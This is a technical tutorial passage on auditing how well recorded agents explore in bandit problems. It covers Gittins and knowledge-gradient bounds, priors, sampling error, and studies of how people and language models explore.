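When rewards are discounted and the horizon is infinite, the auditor can put an upper bound on each arm's Gittins index instead of on total reward. Gutin and Farias (2016), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, start from the game that defines the index, in which the agent either keeps playing a risky arm or retires to a safe one that yields a reward of λ. In their version, an agent that hasn't retired after K pulls learns the risky arm's true mean and then permanently chooses the better arm. The extra information can't hurt the agent, so the λ needed to make it retire is at least as high as in the original game, and the resulting index is never below the true one.

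With K = 1, the optimistic index is the λ that solves

$$\lambda=\mu+\gamma\,E\big[\max(\lambda-R,\,0)\big],$$

where R is a draw of the arm's true average from the agent's beliefs, μ is its mean and γ is the discount factor. A standard root-finding method solves the equation in a few steps. Larger values of K give a closer bound but require a small stopping problem for each arm.

This upper bound can settle the earlier example, in which the knowledge gradient (KG) wrongly picked arm B at a discount factor of 0.9. The KG index never exceeds the Gittins index, so the Gittins index lies between the KG index and the upper bound.

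| | KG index (lower bound) | Gittins index | Optimistic index (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A, Beta(1,2) | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Arm B, Beta(1,3) | 0.354 | 0.380 | 0.452 |

If the lower bound on arm A's Gittins index is above the upper bound on arm B's, A has the higher index. An auditor can then flag a pull of B as a mistake without computing either index exactly. This is valid only if the conditions of the Gittins theorem hold and the auditor uses the correct discount factor.

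The bracket isn't always narrow enough. In the known-standard problem, the unknown arm's optimistic index is 1/2 at a discount factor of 0.75, so exploring cannot be worthwhile at discount factors of 0.75 or below. The true break-even point is about 0.892. The bound therefore rules out exploring for effective horizons of up to 4 pulls, while the exact limit is 9.25 pulls.

Gutin and Farias report that for success-or-failure arms the one-step index was off by around 15 per cent and the three-step index (K = 3) by about 4 per cent. The error mattered much less when they used the index to choose arms. In 1,000 trials of 1,000 pulls each, with ten arms and a discount factor that rose over time, mean regret was 18.12 with the one-step index, 18.00 with the three-step index, 17.52 with true Gittins indices and 19.03 with IDS. A trial took 0.19 seconds with the one-step index, 0.89 with the three-step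 index and 8.11 with IDS, while the exact indices took hours. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, cites results showing that approximately computed indices can give approximately optimal policies.

The one-step formula ignores observation noise. It assumes that a single pull reveals an arm's true value, however many pulls that would really take. The bound is therefore loosest for noisy arms, and a policy based on it can overvalue them. In the five-arm test with different noise levels, Min and colleagues measured a regret of 151.61 for the optimistic index and 94.63 for IDS.

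### Limits from the theory of choosing computations

Computer scientists faced the same problem when deciding how long a program should compute before acting. A game-playing program can run another simulation before each move, but each simulation takes time. Only the move it finally makes earns a reward, so this is an offline problem with a penalty for every observation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves several results for this problem that an auditor can use directly.

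One result is a limit on the average amount of sampling. If each observation costs c, then an optimal agent satisfies

$$E[\text{number of observations}]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{VPI}}{c}.$$

An optimal agent spends no more on observations, on average, than perfect information is worth. In the uniform-prior example, perfect information is worth 0.125 and each observation has a price of 0.01, so the optimal agent makes at most 12.5 observations on average. An auditor can flag an agent whose average over many runs is higher.

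The limit doesn't apply to a single run. Hay and colleagues give an example much like the known-standard problem. The known arm gives a reward of 1/2, and the other arm is equally likely to have a success probability of 1/3 or 2/3. If each observation subtracts 0.005 from the reward, the optimal agent keeps sampling until successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of observations leaves them level with probability 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3), so the search can last arbitrarily long. Perfect information is worth 1/12, which equals the deduction for 16.7 observations, but the optimal agent makes 18 or more in about 1 run in 660. An auditor who saw only such a run might wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't stop checking.

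For some priors there is also a firm limit on every run. With a uniform prior on the unknown arm and a known arm that pays s, the next observation is worth at most s(1 − s)/(n + 3) after n observations. This ceiling only falls as n grows. Once it drops to the price, no later observation can be worth buying on its own, and Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal agent then stops too. It therefore makes at most

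$$\frac{s(1-s)}{c}-3$$

observations, rounded up if necessary. At s = 1/2 and a price of 0.01, the limit is 22. At a price of 1/12 it is zero, which settles the prices between 0.083 and 0.125 that perfect information left open. An agent that buys at any price in that range has made a mistake.

The one-step value is a lower bound, as in the earlier test for stopping too early. Hay and colleagues give a tighter lower bound for independent arms, called the "blinkered" value. It is the value of the best plan that samples only one arm, as often as needed, and then chooses. In a test with 25 arms, an agent that used the blinkered value did much better than one that looked a single step ahead. The one-step agent soon reached a point where no single observation could change its choice. An auditor can use the blinkered value to show that an agent stopped too early, even when the one-step value is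 zero.

Bounds on Gittins indices don't carry over to this setting. In another example from the paper, one arm is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with each value equally likely. The agent can give up 0.2 of reward to learn either arm's value. It should check the first arm when a third, known arm is worth little, but the second when the known arm is worth somewhat more, a reversal that no score calculated from each arm alone could produce.

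Hay and colleagues also derive upper bounds, which don't require a prior, on the value of testing one arm a fixed number of times given the averages observed so far. A program that used these bounds to choose simulations won up to 64 per cent of its games of Go on a small board against a standard search method, which shows that they are useful for making decisions. But they don't bound what a flexible plan across several arms could gain, and without a prior they can't be used to show that an agent departed from Bayes-optimal behaviour.

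The one-step value (the lower bound) and the value of perfect information (the upper bound) can be far apart. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, point out that the upper bound can be very loose when there are many unknown facts, because a good agent may investigate only a few of them. They therefore add a third quantity, the value of knowing only the facts that a given computation concerns. It helps to estimate the true value but isn't an upper bound, since the agent may later investigate other facts. The lower bound can be loose too, as *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) warns for programs that plan.

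Which limit is closer to the true value depends on the penalty for each observation. Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact value of continuing in a task where an agent could make up to 29 observations before predicting a yes-or-no outcome, earning 1 for a correct prediction and losing 1 for a wrong one. They fitted that value as a weighted sum of the two limits and the penalty. When the penalty was 0.001, perfect information had a weight of 0.76 and the one-step value 0.46. At a penalty of 0.1 or more, the one-step value had all the weight. An auditor who can't narrow the gap can therefore expect the one-step value to understate the benefit of exploring by the most when the penalty is small.

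## Auditing a recorded agent step by step

An audit combines the lower and upper bounds on the shortfall and ends with a flag, a clearance or no verdict. The order of the steps matters because an auditor who chooses the prior or the claim after reading the record can nearly always find something to object to.

### Fix the prior, the reward and the horizon

The record alone contains none of these. If the agent's instructions stated a prior, the auditor should use it. Otherwise the auditor can estimate one from similar tasks. Suppose the unknown arm in the known-standard problem is a new software tool, and 40 of 200 comparable tools were good. The estimated prior probability that the new tool is good is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.028, so any prior between about 0.143 and 0.257 is plausible.

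Estimating a prior takes more than one pull per task. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover the prior for success-or-failure arms when each task includes at least two pulls of the same arm. With one pull per task, a population of arms that all succeed half the time looks the same as one in which half the arms always succeed and half always fail. Correlations between arms also matter. In the paper's test with six correlated arms and ten pulls per task, an agent that learned only the arms' average rewards levelled off well below one that also learned the correlations.

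The reward must include everything the agent was supposed to care about, measured in one unit. The horizon is the number of choices the agent had reason to expect, which can differ from the length of the log. If nobody knows what the agent expected, the auditor can report the horizons at which the flag would hold. For an agent that never explores in the known-standard problem, the flag holds at horizons of 10 pulls or more.

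### Choose the claim

An auditor who has only a log can test whether a particular action was wrong or whether the agent stopped sampling too early. Making a claim about the whole policy requires running the agent again.

It is easy to claim in hindsight that an agent explored too much. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes an agent that could pay to inspect candidates before choosing one. It found its eventual choice after two cheap inspections, but inspected all 14 candidates, paid 134 and scored 0. A trained version stopped after eight inspections costing 27, made the same choice and scored 0.799. The first agent probably wasted money, but after two inspections it could not have known that the remaining 12 candidates would be no better, and even the trained version kept looking. To support a claim of over-exploration, an auditor has to find an inspection whose price exceeded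 the value of perfect information at that moment. The paper presents these records as illustrations and does not estimate how often such failures occur.

### Reconstruct the beliefs

The auditor starts from the prior and applies Bayes' rule to each observation in the log. As Simchowitz and colleagues note, the resulting belief doesn't depend on which algorithm chose the actions, so an auditor can work out what the evidence supported without knowing how the agent reasoned. This works only if the log contains everything the agent saw. If the agent also read a review of the tool, its choices reflect evidence that the auditor doesn't have.

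Suppose a log of the known-standard problem shows 20 pulls out of a planned 1,000. The agent pulled the known arm 16 times and the unknown arm four times, with one success and three failures. Failures lead by two, so the odds that the unknown arm is good are 1/36, or a chance of 1/37. The arm looks poor, but 980 pulls remain. One available plan is to keep pulling it until failures lead by four, then quit. If the arm is good, the agent avoids quitting with probability 8/9 and gains 0.25 on each pull. If it is bad, the agent makes four more pulls on average and loses 1. The plan's expected gain is

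1/37 × 8/9 × 980 × 0.25 − 36/37 × 1 = 4.9.

An agent that has given up for good at this point has a shortfall of at least 4.9 from here on.

### Match the bounds to the problem

The auditor should solve the problem exactly if it is small enough. Otherwise, the best bound depends on what makes the problem hard.

| Problem | Minimum shortfall from | Maximum from |
|---|---|---|
| Each observation has a price and only the final choice pays | KG minus the price | Value of perfect information |
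| One uncertain arm, and one result can change the choice | The one-step KG plan | Perfect information, or the running-estimate penalty |
| One result can't change the choice | A repeated-pull plan that can stop early | The same |
| Some arms reveal facts about others, or the horizon is long | Simulated IDS | Perfect information, with penalties if the arms are independent |

The information ratio can still help judge an agent when observations are free and only a final choice earns a reward. Russo and Van Roy prove that an agent that always takes the most informative action loses at most √(λH₁/T) on its choice in period T, where λ is the ceiling on the information ratio and H₁ is the initial entropy. For T = 1,000 in the known-standard problem, this bound is 0.022. An agent that chose the known arm in every earlier period would lose 0.05 on its final choice. Each time someone uses that choice,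 the loss is at least 0.028 more than if the agent had always taken the most informative action.

### Estimate the agent's value

To value a whole policy, the auditor draws many problems from the prior and runs the agent on each. To value it from a later point, the auditor gives the agent the logged history and draws the problems from the belief at that point. Drawing them from the original prior would be an error. In the example logged above, that would make one arm in five good, when the evidence supports only one in 37.

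Two habits reduce the noise. Edwards and colleagues ran every policy on the same drawn success rates, and scored each choice by the arm's true expected reward instead of its actual payout. Let D be the comparison policy's score minus the agent's on one drawn problem. If D averages D̄ over R problems with standard deviation s, then a minimum shortfall that holds with about 95 per cent confidence is

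$$\bar D-1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R}.$$

In the known-standard problem, the auditor can also run the agent separately on good arms and on bad arms, then weight the two average gains by the prior. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 pulls, and the auditor does 100 runs on good arms and 100 on bad arms. On good arms, the agent settles on the arm in 40 runs, gaining 240 in each, and gains nothing in the other 60. Its average gain is 96, with a standard error of 11.8. On bad arms, it loses 5 on average, with a standard error of 0.5.

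At a prior of 0.2, the agent's gain over never exploring is 0.2 × 96 − 0.8 × 5 = 15.2, with a standard error of 2.4. The plan that quits when failures lead by four gains 47.8, and perfect information limits any policy's gain to 49.8. The agent's shortfall is therefore at least 47.8 − 15.2 − 3.9 = 28.7 and at most 49.8 − 15.2 + 3.9 = 38.5. (Each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, and both together with at least 90.)

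*LatentGym* (2026) separates poor exploration from poor use of the findings by switching agents partway through. The first agent gathers the experience, the second inherits the full history, and the test scores only the rewards after the switch. Keeping the second agent fixed while changing the first compares how well different agents explore. But the rewards after the switch don't reflect the rewards lost during exploration, so an agent that explored far too much could score highest. An auditor should add the rewards from before the switch.

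Repeated runs from one state can also mislead. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measures how similar a model's internal states are when it reaches the same step in different runs. High similarity was associated with more uniform behaviour. But according to the paper, correct and confidently wrong behaviour can look equally stable, so the measure can't show that an agent settled too early. It can still predict from a few partial runs how much the complete runs will vary, which helps the auditor decide where to use the rest of the budget.

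### An agent that never explores, at four horizons

Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.2 always pulls the known arm. It earns exactly 0.5 per pull on average, so its value doesn't need to be estimated. The two-pull plan in the table is the earlier rule that stays with the unknown arm only after two successes.

| Pulls | KG | Two-pull plan | IDS guarantee | Perfect information | Exact shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
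| 4 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | At most 0 | 0 |
| 8 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | At most 0.20 | 0 |
| 13 | No verdict | At least 0.009 | No verdict | At most 0.45 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | No verdict | At least 15.4 | At least 27.6 | At most 49.8 | 47.8 |

With four pulls, the perfect-information test clears the agent. With eight, none of the four tests is conclusive, but the running-estimate penalty would clear the agent.

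At 13 pulls the agent makes a mistake that only the two-pull plan reveals. The audit would put the shortfall between 0.009 and 0.45, a range too wide to be much help in judging whether the mistake matters. The exact recursion gives a shortfall of 0.082, just over 1 per cent of the agent's total reward of 6.5.

At 1,000 pulls, the two-pull plan and the IDS guarantee both flag the agent, but each understates the loss. The minimum shortfall rises to 45.7 when measured against the regret of IDS itself, which is at most 4.33, and to 47.8 when measured against the plan that waits until failures lead by four. KG does not flag the agent even at 1,000 pulls.

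All four records look alike, with the known arm on every line. A single record doesn't prove that the agent never explores, since it may choose at random and explore in other runs. If 30 runs show no exploration, the chance that the agent explores in a given run could still be as high as 0.095. Allowing for that chance lowers the minimum shortfall at 1,000 pulls from 47.8 to about 43.

### A prior the agent does not share

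An agent can act optimally under its own prior and still fail an audit that uses a different one. With 50 pulls, an agent that gives the unknown arm a 0.05 chance of being good is right, under that prior, never to explore. An auditor who gives the arm a 0.2 chance would find a shortfall of at least 1.4. Both calculations are correct, so the auditor should word the flag as a concern about the agent's prior.

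Language models have priors that the task did not specify. Austin and colleagues labelled three arms *Highest*, *Intermediate* and *Lowest*. Qwen3-32B's regret, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), was 0.00 when the labels were true and 0.79 when the top and bottom labels were swapped. With random strings as labels it was 0.16, close to the 0.15 of a standard upper-confidence-bound rule. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with meaningless labels before attributing high regret to the model's exploration.

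A second check is to shift all the rewards, for example by subtracting 100 from each. This doesn't change which choices are optimal, provided the agent's expectations shift too. Austin and colleagues found that negative rewards made models explore substantially more, which suggests that the models already had expectations about the size of rewards.

Another approach is to measure the agent's own beliefs and judge it by those. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, read a model's beliefs about its position in a grid world from its internal activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then split its expected regret exactly into two parts:

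regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information.

The gap is the value an action loses relative to the best single action under the agent's own belief. It helps separate ignorance from inconsistency, but it is a risky test of exploration. In the known-standard problem, a first pull of the unknown arm has a regret of 0.20, which is the sum of the value of perfect information (0.05) and the gap (0.15). If the values cover only the next reward, an auditor would treat that 0.15 as an inconsistency, even when the pull is optimal. The values must also include what the agent can still earn from the information.

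The measurements are also rough. After the model had reasoned, the best guess from its activations gave the right position in only 13.1 per cent of held-out cases, and the inferred values predicted 45.2 per cent of its held-out actions. Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of a failure. The model's answers to direct questions don't always match its actions either. In three of their examples, it gave the correct answer that a wall blocked the way and then moved into the wall.

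### A prior that is false

A prior can be wrong even if everyone accepts it. More data usually corrects the error, but it may not when the agent chooses which data to collect. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contrasts active learning with passive learning on this point. Someone who watches an unknown arm being pulled will learn its success rate whatever they believed at first, but an agent that thinks the arm is poor doesn't pull it and so never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

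Simchowitz and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for Thompson sampling. Let δ be the total variation distance between the true prior and the false one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let N be the number of pulls and B the largest possible difference between arms' average rewards. Then the false prior changes the expected total reward by at most

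$$2N^2\,\delta\,B.$$

One factor of N comes from the growing chance that the false prior has changed some choice. On average, the beliefs at each step differ by at most 2δ, so after N steps the chance that the two agents' records differ is at most 2Nδ. The other factor comes from the size of the loss, because once the records differ, the agent may lose B on every pull. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of this limit, in problems with many more arms than pulls, so the square can't be removed in general.

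The limit is often too loose to be useful. For priors of 0.2 and 0.3 in the known-standard problem, δ is 0.1 and B is 0.25. Over ten pulls the formula gives a limit of 5, but no agent can lose more than 2.5. The limit is informative only when the number of pulls, N, is below 1/(2δ), which is five here.

The proof also requires an algorithm whose choices change gradually with its beliefs. Simchowitz and colleagues give a counterexample, an algorithm that always pulls a certain arm if its prior gives that arm any chance of being best, so a tiny change in the prior can completely change its behavior. Their result covers a version of KG that uses random samples, but the limit grows with the number of samples, so it gives no assurance for the exact calculation. Exact KG can be very sensitive, as its sudden switch to exploring between priors of 0.25 and 0.26 showed. If the true chance of a good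 arm is 0.26, that switch adds about 43 to the reward over 1,000 pulls. Nobody knows in advance whether a language model's choices change gradually, so an auditor can't apply the limit to one without evidence that they do.

Liu and Li (2015) show in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* how regret depends on the probability p that the prior gives to the true state of the world. The worst-case regret of Thompson sampling after T pulls grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p)T) when p is near 1. Cutting p from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles √(T/p).

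An auditor can avoid much of this sensitivity by fixing the comparison policy before varying the prior. For example, the plan "quit when failures lead by four" does not depend on a prior. Its advantage over the agent is an average across possible worlds, weighted by the prior, so changing the prior changes the advantage by at most 2NBδ. This bound grows with N instead of N², and over ten pulls it is 0.5 instead of 5.

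A worse error is using a model that excludes the truth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls the behaviour of Thompson sampling in that case poorly understood, and analyses it for two arms. Suppose the unknown arm succeeds 55 per cent of the time, which is better than the known arm but a rate the known-standard problem doesn't allow. The plan that quits when failures lead by four would abandon this arm in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 1 in 81 that the model predicts for a good arm. Varying the prior between 0.1 and 0.3 would not reveal this, so the auditor also has to try other success rates.

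### Costs missing from the reward

An agent may avoid an arm because trying it could do harm that the recorded reward leaves out. To find how much unrecorded harm per pull would cancel the flag, the auditor can divide the plan's expected gain by the number of times the plan pulls the unknown arm.

At 13 pulls, the two-pull plan gains 0.009 and pulls the unknown arm 3.1 times on average. A hidden penalty of 0.003 per pull of that arm, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that loses 3 units of reward, would cancel the flag. At 1,000 pulls, the patient plan gains 47.8 and pulls the unknown arm about 204 times, so the penalty would have to reach 0.23 per pull, nearly as much as a good arm adds. Most reasonable doubts about the reward would therefore cancel the first flag but not the second.

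Expected reward also does not account for attitudes to risk. The patient plan loses about 2 units of reward in the 80 per cent of problems where the arm is bad. If the agent was told to avoid losses, the auditor needs a reward that includes that aim.

### Sampling error and repeated testing

Detecting a small shortfall by simulation takes many runs. The two-pull plan's gain at 13 pulls averages 0.009, with a standard deviation of 1.34 between runs, so it would take about 82,000 runs to show that the gain is at least two standard errors above zero. Scoring actual payouts would take even more, because the agent's own 13 coin tosses add a variance of 3.25. Here the auditor can calculate the average exactly and should not simulate. For the patient plan at 1,000 pulls, the same formula gives about 18 runs. That is too few to trust, because the whole gain comes from the one arm in five that is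 good, and there is a 2 per cent chance that 18 draws include no good arm.

Agents that explore too little tend to have the most variable results. In Russo and Van Roy's ten-arm experiment, the reported standard errors imply that the standard deviation of regret across runs was about 67 for KG and 18 for IDS. Estimating mean regret to within 5, at two standard errors, therefore takes about 720 runs for KG and 50 for IDS. With only ten runs of KG, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none will come from the worst tenth of its outcomes.

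A single log could make the same agent look excellent or hopeless when outcomes are as polarized as they are in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* on the two-peer test. Even the average over 30 runs is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.09 for the better peer's share if half the runs settle on each peer.

Testing many states also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 states of an agent that acts optimally in all of them, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect ten false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each flag then needs a margin of 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.645, which takes about 4.5 times as many runs. The correction remains valid when the tests are related, as they are for states from the same run. A method that needs fewer runs is to use half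 of them to find the most suspicious state and the other half to test only that state.

Bounds that the auditor calculates exactly have no sampling error and need no correction, however many states they cover.

### Vary the prior and report which flags survive

Last, the auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible prior. This doesn't require rerunning the agent if the auditor kept separate averages for good and bad arms. In the invented example, changing the prior from 0.2 to 0.143 lowers the minimum shortfall from 28.7 to 21.3, so the flag remains.

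For the agent that never explores, the table shows the probability of a good arm above which exploring is worthwhile. It also shows the result of the exact calculation using the estimate from 200 tools.

| Pulls | Exploring pays above | Verdict at a prior of 0.2 | Verdict across 0.143 to 0.257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.324 | Cleared | Cleared |
| 8 | 0.227 | Cleared | No verdict |
| 13 | 0.166 | Shortfall of 0.082 | No verdict |
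| 1,000 | 0.003 | Shortfall of 47.8 | Shortfall of at least 33.6 |

The flag at 13 pulls was correct at a prior of 0.2 but doesn't hold across the range of priors, and neither does the clearance at eight pulls. The change at eight pulls matters little, because even at a prior of 0.257 the agent would lose only about 0.05. The flag at 1,000 pulls holds across the range, but the auditor should report the smallest figure, 33.6. Requiring a flag to hold at every prior makes false alarms rarer, so this step needs no further correction for repeated testing. The auditor would need a correction if they searched the range for any single prior that produced a flag.

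How well a flag holds up also depends on which test produced it. Each test would flag the agent if the chance of a good arm were above that test's threshold, listed in this table.

| Test | 13 pulls | 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| KG | 0.286 | 0.2505 |
| Two-pull plan | 0.196 | 0.102 |
| IDS guarantee | 0.79 | 0.060 |
| Exact answer | 0.166 | 0.003 |

At 13 pulls, the two-pull plan's flag disappears if the prior falls from 0.2 to 0.195. Reporting only that the agent failed at a prior of 0.2 would hide how close the result was.

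The thresholds in the last row are also useful when people disagree about the prior, because the auditor can report which beliefs would justify the agent's choices and let the reader judge those beliefs. Never exploring over 13 pulls is reasonable for anyone who thinks that fewer than about one in six such arms is good, but over 1,000 pulls that threshold falls to about one in 330.

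## What tests on people and AI agents have found

Cognitive scientists have tested the knowledge gradient (KG) as a model of how people explore. No published study seems to use KG or the information ratio to judge a current language model. Most studies of AI agents compare the agents with a confidence-bound rule or measure how widely they search. Only a few compute an exact optimum.

### People choosing among four arms

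In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu analysed the choices of 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 four-armed bandit games of 15 pulls each. The arms' success rates came from a Beta(2,2) distribution, which favours rates near one half. Participants knew that all the rates came from the same distribution, but not which one. A game this size has about 490,000 possible belief states, few enough for Zhang and Yu to compute the Bayes-optimal policy.

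Zhang and Yu paired each decision rule with two models of learning, one in which the person assumes that success rates stay fixed, and one in which the person assumes that an arm's rate may change before any pull and so gives old results less weight. They then measured how well each pair predicted choices in games left out of the fitting. Knowledge gradient (KG) with the second learning model predicted best. It beat the optimal policy, "win-stay-lose-shift" (which repeats an arm after a success and leaves it after a failure), and a rule that explores at random with a fixed probability. The fit implied that people acted as if rates changed about once every five pulls.

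In *Cheap but Clever*, Zhang and Yu (2013) used the same data with a different learning model, which starts with an uncertain estimate of how rewarding the games are and updates it after every result. KG again predicted people's choices best. One of the rules it beat usually picks the arm that looks best and otherwise the one tried least. That rule is the closest either study came to testing information-directed sampling (IDS), which did not yet exist.

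KG can serve as a standard of correct exploration only if it earns nearly as much as the optimal policy, however well it fits people's choices. In *Cheap but Clever*, a KG agent with the correct prior earned almost the same distribution of rewards as the optimal policy. *Forgetful Bayes* provides weaker evidence, reporting that KG matched more than 90 per cent of the optimal policy's choices.

A method can agree with nearly all of a plan's choices and still earn much less when it makes its own. In the known-standard problem with 1,000 pulls, a patient plan quits the unknown arm when failures lead by four. KG disagrees with this plan only when the plan pulls the unknown arm and that arm's successes don't outnumber its failures, which happens about 6.2 times per run on average. KG therefore agrees with 99.4 per cent of the plan's choices. But a KG agent that makes its own choices earns 47.8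 less than the plan, or about 9 per cent, because it never tries the unknown arm.

Both papers also remark that KG is exactly optimal when there are only two arms, which *Cheap but Clever* credits to the 2008 paper by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik. This holds for the offline problem with normal rewards but not for bandits in general. For example, KG fails on the known-standard problem, which has two arms.

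The data suggest that people fell short of the optimum. Their rewards had nearly the same distribution as those of win-stay-lose-shift, which drops even a good arm after a single failure. People also often left an arm straight after a success, which the optimal policy never did. Leaving after a success is a mistake if the arms are independent and the player knows the prior. But participants had to learn the prior as they played, so a success on one arm also raised the expected reward of the others. Before flagging those switches as mistakes, an auditor would have to find the optimal policy for a player who starts out unsure of the prior.

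### Language models against an exact optimum

Researchers use these methods with language models to make decisions, not to judge an agent's exploration. *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses KG to decide which prompt to test next. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) uses a Gittins index to decide which evaluations are worth running. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* sketches an agent that uses IDS to choose its own actions.

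*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a true measurement of shortfall. A player samples four buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. The biased button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Samples earn nothing, so this is an offline problem. Exact dynamic programming shows that the player should always sample the available button most likely to be biased, and at the end name the most likely of all four. This policy identifies the biased button in 67.8 per cent of games.

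Forty-six people played 100 games each and succeeded in about 61 per cent of them, roughly the same as the best language models. To separate poor sampling from poor use of the samples, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have succeeded by drawing the best conclusion from their own samples. The gap between that figure and 67.8 per cent is the sampling loss, and the rest of the player's loss comes from inference.

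Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one model setting. When they reasoned at length before answering, several models matched or beat people at inference. Across the eight models tested with and without longer reasoning, it reduced inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and sampling loss by only 3.0. Some of the models' errors were invalid choices, such as picking an unavailable button, which the human interface didn't allow. When the researchers excluded games with invalid samples, longer reasoning still reduced inference loss more than sampling loss.

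Sampling loss is a shortfall caused by poor exploration, provided the player knew the probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent. Measuring it requires no comparison policy, because the optimum is known exactly. The same task could also test the two yardsticks. The most probable button is always the most informative one, so a rule that maximizes information gain makes the optimal choice. KG does worse because it can be zero for all four buttons. This happens after three reds in a row from one button, when no single further result could change which button looks best. An auditor who relied on KG would then have no basis for preferring any button, even with ten rounds left.

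### When the optimum knows more than the agent

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-8B on a search task. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check boxes before choosing one, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ. The researchers ran 100 games, varying γ and the probability that each box held the prize. Only some agents saw those probabilities.

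| Agent | Sees the probabilities | Matches the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Yes | 100% | 0.649 |
| Answers directly | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasons first | No | 23% | 0.476 |
| Answers directly | Yes | 20% | 0.436 |
| Reasons first | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |

The apparent serious failure of exploration in the third row is not grounds for a flag, because the reference policy had information that the agent lacked. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities should treat the boxes as equally likely. If the values of γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 are equally common, the best such an agent can expect is about 0.50. The agent's 0.476 is within sampling error of that.

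The agent in the fourth row saw the probabilities and still earned 0.213 less than the reference policy, a gap too large to attribute to chance over 100 games. The agent in the last row came within 0.024 of the reference policy.

The match rates are less reliable than the rewards, because the reference policy isn't always optimal. It chooses a box if that box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise checks the most probable one. If there are three equally likely boxes and γ is 0.4, choosing at once earns 1/3 on average, while the reference policy checks a box first and earns 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27. An agent that correctly chose at once would count as a mismatch. The rewards are still informative, because an agent that earns less on average than the reference policy falls short of the optimum by at least the difference.

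A second task required the agent to load a data file in an unknown format. It could test parts of the format first or just run its code, and both actions reduced the reward. Ding and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the probable format from the file's name. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without those estimates always tested before running anything, even when a failed run carried a smaller penalty than a test. An agent trained with them adjusted its choices to the penalties and earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent. Both agents had access to the same training examples, so the better one is a fair comparison policy. The first agent's shortfall is therefore at least 0.009, before allowing for sampling error.

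Agents trained from scratch on bandits should be easier to audit, since the designer chooses the prior and the horizon. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) trains agents on two arms that each give success or failure, with 40 pulls per game and a discount factor of 0.95, and treats the Gittins policy as optimal. That policy is only approximately optimal when the number of pulls is fixed, since in an endless game about 13 per cent of the discounted weight would fall after the 40th pull. An auditor could compute the exact optimal policy by recursion over about 136,000 belief states.

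### Confidence bounds and statistical search as comparators

Most studies compare the agent with a method that is itself suboptimal. This can still show that the agent falls short of optimal if the method earns more than the agent on average over a prior, but many studies test only a few fixed problems.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* compared Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a UCB rule in a delegation experiment with two peers, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that picks a peer at random and never switches gets the worse peer in half of its runs and loses 0.1 correct answers per round in those runs, which averages 2.5 over 50 rounds. An agent that alternates between the peers throughout also loses 2.5. The two agents therefore earn the same on average, although a chart of their choices would make the first look reckless and the second diligent.

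The peers are also hard to tell apart. Even after 25 tries of each, the worse peer would look better in about 24 per cent of runs, counting half of the ties, so some runs will inevitably get stuck on it. To claim a minimum shortfall, the researchers would need to draw many pairs of peers from a prior and show that UCB earned more on average.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Gemini models with UCB and Thompson sampling on bandit problems with three and five arms. The study drew each arm's success rate from a uniform prior between 0 and 1. One prompt told the model to maximize reward by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success. Another told it to maximize reward by finding out which arm that was. Models given the first prompt often settled early on a worse arm. The second prompt lowered regret, and GPT-4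 did best with it.

Sasso and colleagues report regret, but the auditor could use their data to calculate a minimum shortfall. If GPT-4 has less regret with the second prompt than with the first, its shortfall with the first is at least the difference, provided a uniform prior was reasonable for both. The auditor could also compute the full shortfall for small problems. A problem with three arms and 50 pulls has about 32 million belief states, which an ordinary computer can handle.

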